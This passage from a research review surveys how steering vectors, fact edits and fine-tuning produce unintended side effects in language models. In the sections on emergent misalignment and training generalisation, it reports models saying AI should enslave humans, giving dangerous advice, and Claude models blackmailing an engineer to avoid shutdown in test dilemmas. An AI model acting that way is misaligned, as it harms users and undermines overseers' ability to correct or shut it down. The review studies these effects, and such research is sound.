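Mueller and colleagues could check every concept in their sentences because there were only four. A chatbot's reply can also be cautious, funny, thorough or blunt, and anyone who edits the model to make its replies less flattering needs to know how the edit affects all of these traits. Ong and colleagues measured such side effects for 67 behaviours in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include empathy, humour, asking clarifying questions and fixing code with the smallest possible change.

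### The cross-effect matrix

Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The average difference in activations at one middle layer gave the steering vector.
2. They kept a vector only if it changed its own behaviour in the right direction. This left 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models. They still measured side effects on the behaviours whose vectors failed.
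3. They found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, including negative strengths, and steered at five evenly spaced points in it. At each point the model answered 96 prompts four times.
4. Another language model, the judge, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope is one entry in the cross-effect matrix, and multiplying it by the width of the range gives the total change in score.
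5. They tested whether each average slope differed from zero by more than the variation between prompts would explain. They also corrected for the thousands of tests, so that no more than about 5 percent of the effects they report should be false alarms.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs passed the test, which is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, or 7 to 8 percent of the distance from 1 to 4. Some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (its tendency to offer unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore depend on the particular direction rather than on disturbing the activations in general.

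One pattern explains about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. At one end, replies become more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and background explanation, and at the other they become short and punchy. Response length alone accounts for at most 19 percent of the measured effects. The pattern also doesn't seem to come from the judge confusing similar behaviours, because the strongest pattern in its scores for unsteered replies explains only 9 to 10 percent of their variance.

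This pattern accounts for most of the total size of the side effects, but 43 to 50 percent of the significant ones keep more than half their size after it is subtracted. On the Gemma models, much of the effect on safety-related behaviours also remains. Correcting only for elaborateness would therefore miss these effects.

### Side effects in opposite directions

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each had a significant effect on the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

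No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so a forecast based on it has to give both effects the same sign. A simple example shows how the signs can differ. Let (1, 0) be the steering vector for thoroughness and (0, 1) the one for disclosing uncertainty, and suppose that later layers turn an activation (a, b) into

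thoroughness = a − 0.5b and disclosure = 0.5a + b.

Adding the first vector raises thoroughness by 1 and disclosure by 0.5. Adding the second raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Neither side effect can be inferred from the cosine between the vectors, which is zero.

Side effects also differ in size depending on which of two behaviours is steered. The affected behaviour by itself explains 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour only 5 to 15 percent. If initiative changes easily and harmful-intent detection doesn't, steering harmful-intent detection will usually affect initiative more than steering initiative affects harmful-intent detection, but a symmetric measure predicts equal effects. The best similarity measure explained only 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Whitening, which Park and colleagues used for their causal inner product,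 worked best on the two Gemma models, and plain cosine worked best on Qwen.

These results cast doubt on a common remedy for side effects, which is to make the steering vectors perpendicular. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequential version of this remedy because vectors for several personality traits interfere when they are simply added together. But *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found that steering one of five major personality traits still affected the others when the vectors were perpendicular, and that making them perpendicular could weaken the steering.

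In the thoroughness example, the side effects remain even though the vectors are already perpendicular. An editor who has measured these effects could still cancel them by combining the two vectors if the effects are additive, as they were for Mueller and colleagues' unselective SAE features.

### Forecasting side effects

Measuring the whole matrix takes about 128,000 replies per model, so Ong and colleagues tried to forecast it from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered ones. They trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score for each behaviour from activations four to five layers after the point of steering. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts these later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

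rⱼ · Wvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the steering vector. Swapping the two behaviours changes the forecast, because the steered one enters through its vector and the other through its probe. In the thoroughness example, W leaves activations unchanged and the probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the formula gives the correct effects of 0.5 and −0.5.

The new method correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 percent of the side effects in the tenth it expected to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity scored 66 to 75 percent on the tenth it ranked highest, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method was better at ranking the side effects of an unfamiliar vector, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no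 working steering vector.

An editor could use these forecasts to decide what to test, but not to replace testing, because the top tenth of forecasts contained only 18 to 23 percent of the side effects that turned out to be large. The predicted direction was right for at least 90 percent of those.

The main weakness seems to be the probes. Applying them to the activations measured after steering clearly improved the forecasts on only one of the three models. Probes refitted to the measured side effects did much better, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 for new steering vectors. So a direction that detects thoroughness in ordinary replies is a poor predictor of how steering changes thoroughness.

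### Side effects on safety

The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, ICML 2026) measures how steering one aspect of a model's safety changes others. Its 18 data sets cover nine aspects: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement. The researchers used five methods to steer each of the first five aspects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested each steered model on the rest.

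Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²],

where y and y′ are the scores on a data set before and after steering, and the sum runs over the n data sets outside the target perspective. Changes of 1, 1, 1 and 20 points give an entanglement of about 10, although their average is 5.75, so a single large side effect can dominate the result. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements count as much as deteriorations.

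Entanglement was below 2 percent for reasoning. For social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, it exceeded 10 percent on Llama and reached about 5 percent on the other two models. The worst individual results were far larger, with social behaviours deteriorating by up to 76 percent and interventions on refusal worsening moral judgements by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 28 percent to the left in one model and 25 percent to the right in another, a side effect that a developer trying to reduce hallucination would have little reason to check for.

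Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target kind of prompt. For refusal and hallucination, this usually kept the intended effect and reduced entanglement without eliminating it. It worked badly for bias because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the method added the vector too often.

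### Behaviours that came apart

Vennemeyer and colleagues got much more encouraging results for flattery, steering exaggerated praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims largely separately. In their examples, they varied the truth of the user's claim independently of whether the reply contained praise, so the vector for one behaviour should not include another by accident. Each vector stayed selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours from it.

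Steering was selective in between 11 and 63 percent of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour. A layer counted as selective if steering there changed the target behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as either other behaviour. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the effect on the target was still 4.5 times the largest effect on another behaviour for false agreement, 2.9 times for true agreement and 14.3 times for praise.

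Steering a model by changing its routing gave more mixed results. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found which experts the router most often chose for a concept's words, then made it favour those experts. They did this for nine concepts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured how much more likely the model became to use each concept's words.

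Religion and money both responded strongly to steering, and favouring either concept's experts raised the log-odds of its own words more than those of any other concept. The increase was 2.59 for religion and 1.16 for money. For concepts that responded more weakly, steering affected another concept's words more than the intended ones. Favouring the law experts raised the log-odds of religion words by 0.70 and law words by only 0.55, and favouring the nature experts raised religion words by 1.67 but lowered nature words by 0.40. The overlap between two concepts' experts didn't predict how much steering one affected the other.

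### Why the studies disagree

The number of behaviours measured explains part of the difference. Suppose steering one behaviour changes the other in a third to a half of all pairs, and these effects are independent. Then an edit will leave two other randomly chosen behaviours unchanged in 25 to 45 percent of cases. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested six pairs in each model, and on the same assumptions the chance of finding no change in any of them is at most 9 percent.

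Vennemeyer and colleagues' largest average cross-effect, 7.9 percentage points, is about the same share of its scale as the median side effect in Ong and colleagues' matrix. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare it with a target effect about five times as large and call the steering selective. Ong and colleagues count every effect they can reliably detect. The same edit could be selective and still have detectable side effects. Ong and colleagues' main results don't compare side effects with the effect on the target, so they don't show how selective a typical vector was.

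Other scoring choices also affect the measured side effects. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted whether each reply showed a behaviour, so a reply could become slightly more flattering without changing the count. Their unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims, so a vector that reduced such agreement would have appeared to have no side effect. In long conversations, their vector for false agreement had 13 times the effect of the vector for true agreement in making the model give in to the user earlier, but only 1.4 times the effect on how many times the model changed its position. Athmaram and colleagues' results depend even more on the measure, because the changes they found in word probabilities hardly affected the text the model wrote.

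Steering strength is a less likely explanation. If the later layers respond linearly, doubling the strength doubles both the target effect and the side effects, so their ratio stays the same. Ong and colleagues found only slight departures from linearity at strengths where the text stayed coherent. Strength matters a great deal outside such limits. Siu and colleagues normally rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, and dropping this rule often more than doubled entanglement for refusal and hallucination. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the target trait rose and then fell as the strength increased, while the replies became steadily less coherent. A change in another behaviour may then only reflect the loss of coherence.

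### Three causes of a cross-effect

One possible cause is a badly estimated direction, such as a flattery vector that also encodes length because the flattering examples were longer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose a simple check on the examples:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where μ is the difference between the two averages and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the two sets. Across six models and 38 data sets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly a vector changed its target. In simulated data with a known true direction, it had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimate matched that direction.

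Bas and Novak found no such relation across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). But they used the size of the difference without dividing by the variance, and they measured the average trait score rather than how that score changed with steering strength. The two results therefore don't directly conflict.

A high ratio doesn't rule out the problem with length. If every flattering example were longer, that difference would increase μ and raise the ratio. Matching examples for length would be a better safeguard, as would a balanced design like the one Vennemeyer and colleagues used. The steering method matters too. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against one kind of hallucination, one method also reduced the other kind and another made it worse. Since the model and target were the same, at least part of the side effect came from how the researchers built or applied the vector.

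The second cause is a shared mechanism in the model, which a better estimate of the direction may not remove. *Behavioral Couplings* created one deliberately by training a model on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. Steering the model towards owls then also made it favour acacias. Even after the researchers removed the acacia direction from the owl vector, up to 70 percent of replies still named the acacia as the model's favourite tree. Steering a model that had not seen the documents did not have this effect. The link appeared only at certain layers and strengths, so an editor who knew about it might be able to avoid it by steering at others.

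Sycophancy may involve a shared mechanism of this kind. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects without evidence with how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported objections made it give in 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but its rate of justified corrections also fell by 49 to 54 points. Steering produced similar trade-offs. Many of the same neurons and attention heads contributed to both behaviours, and the steering vectors for the two behaviours pointed partly in the same direction. Making the vectors perpendicular helped only modestly, and only in some models.

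The sharing can't be complete, though. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by about 10 points. These findings are also compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, because their models could already answer the questions correctly and never had to change their answers to agree with a true claim.

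Finally, some side effects are correct because the two concepts are linked in meaning. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards answering only what the user asked reduced its use of examples by 0.92 points. Some reduction was necessary, because unrequested examples are part of what the steering was meant to remove. Likewise, a developer who removes flattery should expect a score for "makes the user feel admired" to fall.

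Ong and colleagues checked whether such links explain their matrix by identifying pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered replies. These pairs made up 12 to 17 percent of the significant effects, about their share of all pairs, so behaviours that exclude each other don't account for the couplings. The check doesn't cover behaviours that naturally go together, such as giving a fuller explanation and giving an example.

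The pattern from terse to elaborate replies could therefore have any of the three causes. The prompts that express a behaviour may ask for more detail, the model may control all detail through one mechanism, or many of the behaviours may take more words to express. Rebuilding the vectors from prompts matched for detail would help separate the first explanation from the other two. To test the third, people could try to write replies that show more initiative without being more elaborate. If they can do this easily and the steered model can't, the link comes from the model or the vector, not from the meaning of the words.

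## Do changes to a model's weights stay confined to their target?

Unlike a steering vector, a change to the weights applies to every prompt, so its side effects can affect conversations unrelated to the edit. These side effects are easiest to study when the edit changes a fact, because we can say in advance which other answers should change and which should stay the same. This would be much harder for an edit to flattery. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, for example, the model should also place it in France but still name the same architect.

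### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The model runs normally, and the researchers record every activation.
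2. They add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. They keep the noise but restore one activation to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject.

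Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject into a key k, and the matrix returns a value Wk, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To insert a new fact, the editor averages the key for "Space Needle" over a number of short texts and calls the result k\*. The editor then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The new matrix is

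W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The matrix now returns v\* for k\*, and the total squared change for the sampled keys is as small as it can be. In one test, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8 percent of edits.

The formula also gives the side effects at that layer. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

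Every other key therefore receives the same change, multiplied by a number that depends on how similar that key is to k\*. If C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 percent of the change. Only keys for which this number is zero are unaffected.

Other facts about the same subject are particularly hard to leave unchanged. A language model reads from left to right, so when it processes "Needle" in "The Space Needle was designed by", it has not yet reached "designed by". The key is the same as in a prompt about the city, so the edited matrix returns the same v\*. No change to this one matrix can make its output at that token differ between the two prompts. Later layers have to distinguish them, using a value that the editor optimised for the city.

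### What should follow from an edit and what should not

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that a new fact implies its ripple effects. When Lionel Messi joins a new team, for example, his league changes too, and perhaps his country of residence. Their six tests cover what should change and what should not. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should:

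- name Prince as that person's sibling in turn;
- be able to give the profession of Prince's new sibling;
- include the new sibling among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the same answer about Prince Roger Nelson, which is his full name;
- still list his other siblings;
- still name the same mother.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, yet the weight-editing methods averaged only 38 to 66 percent accuracy. The edits usually carried over to a subject's other names, but they often failed to change facts that should have changed and altered facts that should not have. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got only 26.5 percent of the logical consequences right and kept only 37.6 percent of the subject's unrelated facts. The shared key may explain much of the damage to unrelated facts.

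Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing any weights by putting the new fact in a prompt that began with "Imagine that". For well-known subjects in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method scored 57.2 percent on logical consequences, compared with 22.0 percent for ROME, and 78.0 percent on unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 20.6 percent. The network can therefore separate many of these facts when the new one is in the prompt, so ROME's failure to separate them comes at least partly from how it makes the edit.

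Side effects can also reach unrelated subjects. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard test missed such errors because its questions about other subjects never mentioned the edited subject. The researchers put the edited fact in front of each question and counted how often the model still ranked the correct answer above the answer introduced by the edit.

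| GPT-J, six billion parameters | Standard test | With the edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

Part of the drop occurs without editing, because the unedited model also tended to repeat a word it had just read. But the scores of ROME and MEMIT fell about twice as far as the unedited model's. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise separates ripple effects among facts about one subject from those among facts whose internal representations overlap. Tests based on the subject's name often miss the second kind.

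### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using the ripple-effect questions. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so, and so did 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

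One of the five was AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that collects keys for existing knowledge and allows only updates that have no effect on them. It still disturbed 71.2 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same, the highest figure of the five. The guarantee covers only the collected keys. If one of them is nearly parallel to the edited key, the update can act only on the small part of the edited key that the two don't share, so it has to be much larger and may disturb facts whose keys weren't collected.

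A related problem arises when editing facts that should change together. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values must be 1 apart, the matrix that maps keys to values must stretch some direction by a factor of at least ten. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They plan the new values for neighbouring facts jointly, which improved their measures of both kinds of ripple effect by at least 7 percent. They also skip an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. Huang and colleagues found that harmful changes were more common where the facts to be preserved lay close together or close to the edited one, though they stress that this is only a correlation.

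*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether successful edits change a model's knowledge at all. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine recent methods failed on such negated questions across four data sets. When the edit instead used the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the models still tended to answer "English" to the positive question. Models also performed worse when they had to classify the new fact as true or false.

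Liu and colleagues suggest that the edit creates a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that depends little on the surrounding words. This fits how the lookup works, because "is" and "is not" come after the name and can't affect its key. The edit is made from one sentence and one desired answer, which are consistent with both a new fact and a mere association between two words. Liu and colleagues argue that standard tests can't distinguish these because they contain no cases in which the new word would be wrong.

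Other scoring choices can hide failures. An editor that changes nothing would get a perfect score for selectivity, and *HiEdit* (2026), which made 8,000 edits to a model one after another, found that some methods preserved unrelated facts well only because their edits had largely failed. Many tests also use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct beginning of an answer and has to supply the next token. A model can pass such a test even if it would never have begun the answer that way. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore also tests free generation. Some methods do much worse on it, according to a 2025 study that Liu and colleagues cite.

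### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

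These numbers partly reflect how easy it was to insert the new answer. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But such high success across layers is still evidence against the assumption, since an edit could override a fact from many places where tracing had not found it. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. In the variant designed to match causal tracing most closely, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

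Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for a behaviour, truthfulness. An earlier study had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the Alpaca model, then steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones. But when they replaced the simple steering vectors with edits optimised for each set of heads, editing 16 random heads was often as good as editing the selected ones, and about as good as fine-tuning all the layers' attention outputs.

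They also tried editing single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five were each enough on their own to match the fine-tuned model, and probes had not picked out any of the five as good at detecting truthfulness. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a model represents a behaviour. An editor also has several candidate edits that score equally well on truthfulness and informativeness, the two qualities judged, but might differ in all their other effects.

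### Narrow training that changed a model broadly

In a fact edit, the developer at least specifies which statement should change. In fine-tuning, the model can learn more from the examples than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

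The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions about other subjects. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans and recommended something dangerous to a bored user. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these eight questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

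In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code had almost none when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. The two insecure-code datasets differed in whether the assistant was deceiving the user. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so more often than the insecure-code models, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the effect was more than a weaker tendency to refuse.

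Later studies found internal features that many of these changes share. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they linked to toxic characters in the training text, became more active in the misaligned models. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

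*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found a direction for misalignment by averaging a misaligned model's activations. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data, so the different training sets had apparently led to much the same internal change.

### Training that did not reach far enough

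A change can also stay too narrow when developers want it to spread. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misaligned actions on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

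The rate was much lower, about 3 percent, when the training replies also discussed the model's values and ethics, and it fell to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. However, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

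Another data set came closer to the broad change that the developers wanted. In these conversations, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. With 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the assistant faced, and it did better in an older version of the audits. Changing who faced the dilemma was not enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why), the rate rose to 19 percent.

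Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although they looked nothing like the test. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research plans, that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

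### Several changes that fit the same examples

Both problems can be failures of identification, meaning that the training examples fit more than one change to the model. The insecure-code examples fit a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged, but they also fit a model that is generally willing to harm people. The dilemmas fit a model with better values, but also one that has learned to recognise a certain kind of test. The developer gets whichever change the training procedure reaches more easily.

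A small calculation shows how. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice can change two numbers in a model, both initially zero. The number n affects only medical answers, and g affects all answers:

bad medical advice = n + 2g and bad advice elsewhere = 2g.

The training target is a score of 1 for bad medical advice. The score equals n + 2g, where n is the strength of a narrow route that affects only medical advice and g is the strength of a general route that also affects advice elsewhere. Setting n = 1 and g = 0 would change only medical advice, but every pair with n + 2g = 1 fits the examples equally well. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes g twice as fast as n, because g has twice the effect on the score, and stops at n = 0.2 and g = 0.4. Bad advice elsewhere, which equals 2g, rises to 0.8. If the narrow route had the larger effect, with medical advice equal to 2n + g and advice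 elsewhere equal to g, training would stop at n = 0.4 and g = 0.2, and advice elsewhere would change by only 0.2. The same procedure can therefore spread a change further than intended or not far enough.

Another possible explanation is that the model has only one mechanism for both behaviours. In that case, the n in the calculation wouldn't exist, and no training could change medical advice alone. A developer could test the two explanations by adding evidence about which behaviours should stay the same, in the form of a penalty on changes outside medicine. If a narrow change exists, the penalty should lead training to it. If there is only one mechanism, the penalty should also prevent the model from learning the bad medical advice.

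Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. The model then gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so a narrow change was possible. But the general change fitted the training examples better for its size and held up better when the researchers perturbed it. Without the penalty, training produced the general change. This matches the calculation, where the selective solution requires a total change of length 1 and gradient descent finds one of length 0.45.

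The behaviours do share features, but they can still be separated. Betley and colleagues found further evidence when they trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The model's broader misalignment also appeared only with that phrase. This shows that misalignment can depend on context, though not that it can be separated from insecure code. Anthropic's results also suggest that the behaviours are separable. If a single mechanism produced good conduct, the improvement on the dilemmas would have carried over to the audits, and it did not.

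Facts are a mixed case, because the network as a whole can often separate questions that share a key in the matrix that ROME edits. So whether a selective edit exists depends on which parts of the model the editor may change and how.

The identification reading does not let us predict which change training will produce. That would require knowing how strongly each possible change affects the training loss, which nobody can yet calculate for language models. When Betley's team surveyed researchers before publishing, most did not expect the result. Adding training data is a more practical remedy. The developer with the flattering model could include polite replies that should stay exactly as they are, along with flattering replies to correct. This would rule out changes that reduce politeness as well as flattery, but only in the kinds of conversation the examples cover.

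### Weight disentanglement

Some researchers try to give separate behaviours separate weights. In task arithmetic, the editor fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the original weights θ₀ from the new ones. The difference is a task vector τ. Adding it to the model should teach the task, and subtracting it should remove the task. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state what has to be true for several task vectors to work together. If task t has the inputs Dₜ, and no two tasks share inputs, a model f is weight disentangled when

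f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ),

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to one of the tasks. Each task vector then affects only its own inputs, at any strength αₜ. For example, a vector for reading handwritten digits would leave the classification of satellite photographs unchanged.

They found that pre-trained image models had this property to some degree, while models with random weights did not. To strengthen it, they fine-tuned a linear approximation of the model,

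f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved accuracy by up to 5.8 points when they added several task vectors. When they subtracted a vector to remove a task, accuracy on that task fell by up to 13.1 points more.

In the linear version, the effects of different task vectors always add up, but as with the SAE features that Mueller and colleagues steered in pairs, this doesn't make the vectors selective. A task vector τ leaves the model's output for an input x from another task unchanged only if τ·∇f(x; θ₀) is zero. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (*Mastering Task Arithmetic*, 2025) used this product as a measure of interference and found that penalising it during fine-tuning reduced interference between tasks.

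The definition suits tasks with different inputs. Flattery and politeness appear in replies to the same questions, so the questions can't be divided between them. Someone editing the model would need a definition in which each vector changes one property of an output and leaves its other properties unchanged.

### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) decide before training where in a network the model should learn something. They label some of the training data and block part of the gradient from that data, so that the labelled examples update only a chosen region. In one experiment, an autoencoder learned to represent the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. In another, a small language model trained on children's stories learned about forests in a set of extra units. Removing those units made the model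 worse at stories about forests, and the ability was harder to restore by retraining than it was after other removal methods.

The labels don't have to cover every relevant example. Once the chosen region has learned something useful about forests, it also becomes active on unlabelled stories about them, and the rest of the network has less left to learn from those stories. But this also makes the concept's boundaries uncertain. When the researchers routed the word "California" to a single coordinate, training also associated that coordinate with other American states and with Californian cities.

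*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested an improved version by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some articles were mislabelled, the method preserved more of the model's other knowledge, for the same loss of biology, than excluding articles labelled as biology from training did. Fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the lost knowledge as it did after a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that puts potentially dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off.

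These methods are applied during training, so they can't be used to edit an existing model. They also work best when the unwanted material is in separate documents, as most writing on biology is. To route flattery separately from politeness, someone would have to label individual phrases, and some, such as "What a thoughtful question", would need both labels.

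## What assumptions would make a targeted edit well-posed?

Gradient routing has to be applied during training. Once a model is trained, an editor can still measure how each of its behaviours responds to small changes in the activations. For small edits, the editor can then use basic linear algebra to work out whether any selective edits exist, how many there are, and how much damage a measurement error would do.

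### The matrix condition

Choose a layer, a prompt and a list of m behaviours, such as flattery, politeness and accuracy. A model's replies vary from sample to sample, so let the score for each behaviour be an average over many replies. The matrix R has one row for each behaviour and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that coordinate rises, so a small edit v changes the scores by about Rv. To raise behaviour k by 1 and leave the rest of the list unchanged, the edit has to satisfy

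Rv = eₖ,

where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Reversing the sign of v lowers the behaviour instead. The same equation covers edits to weights if R has a column for each weight.

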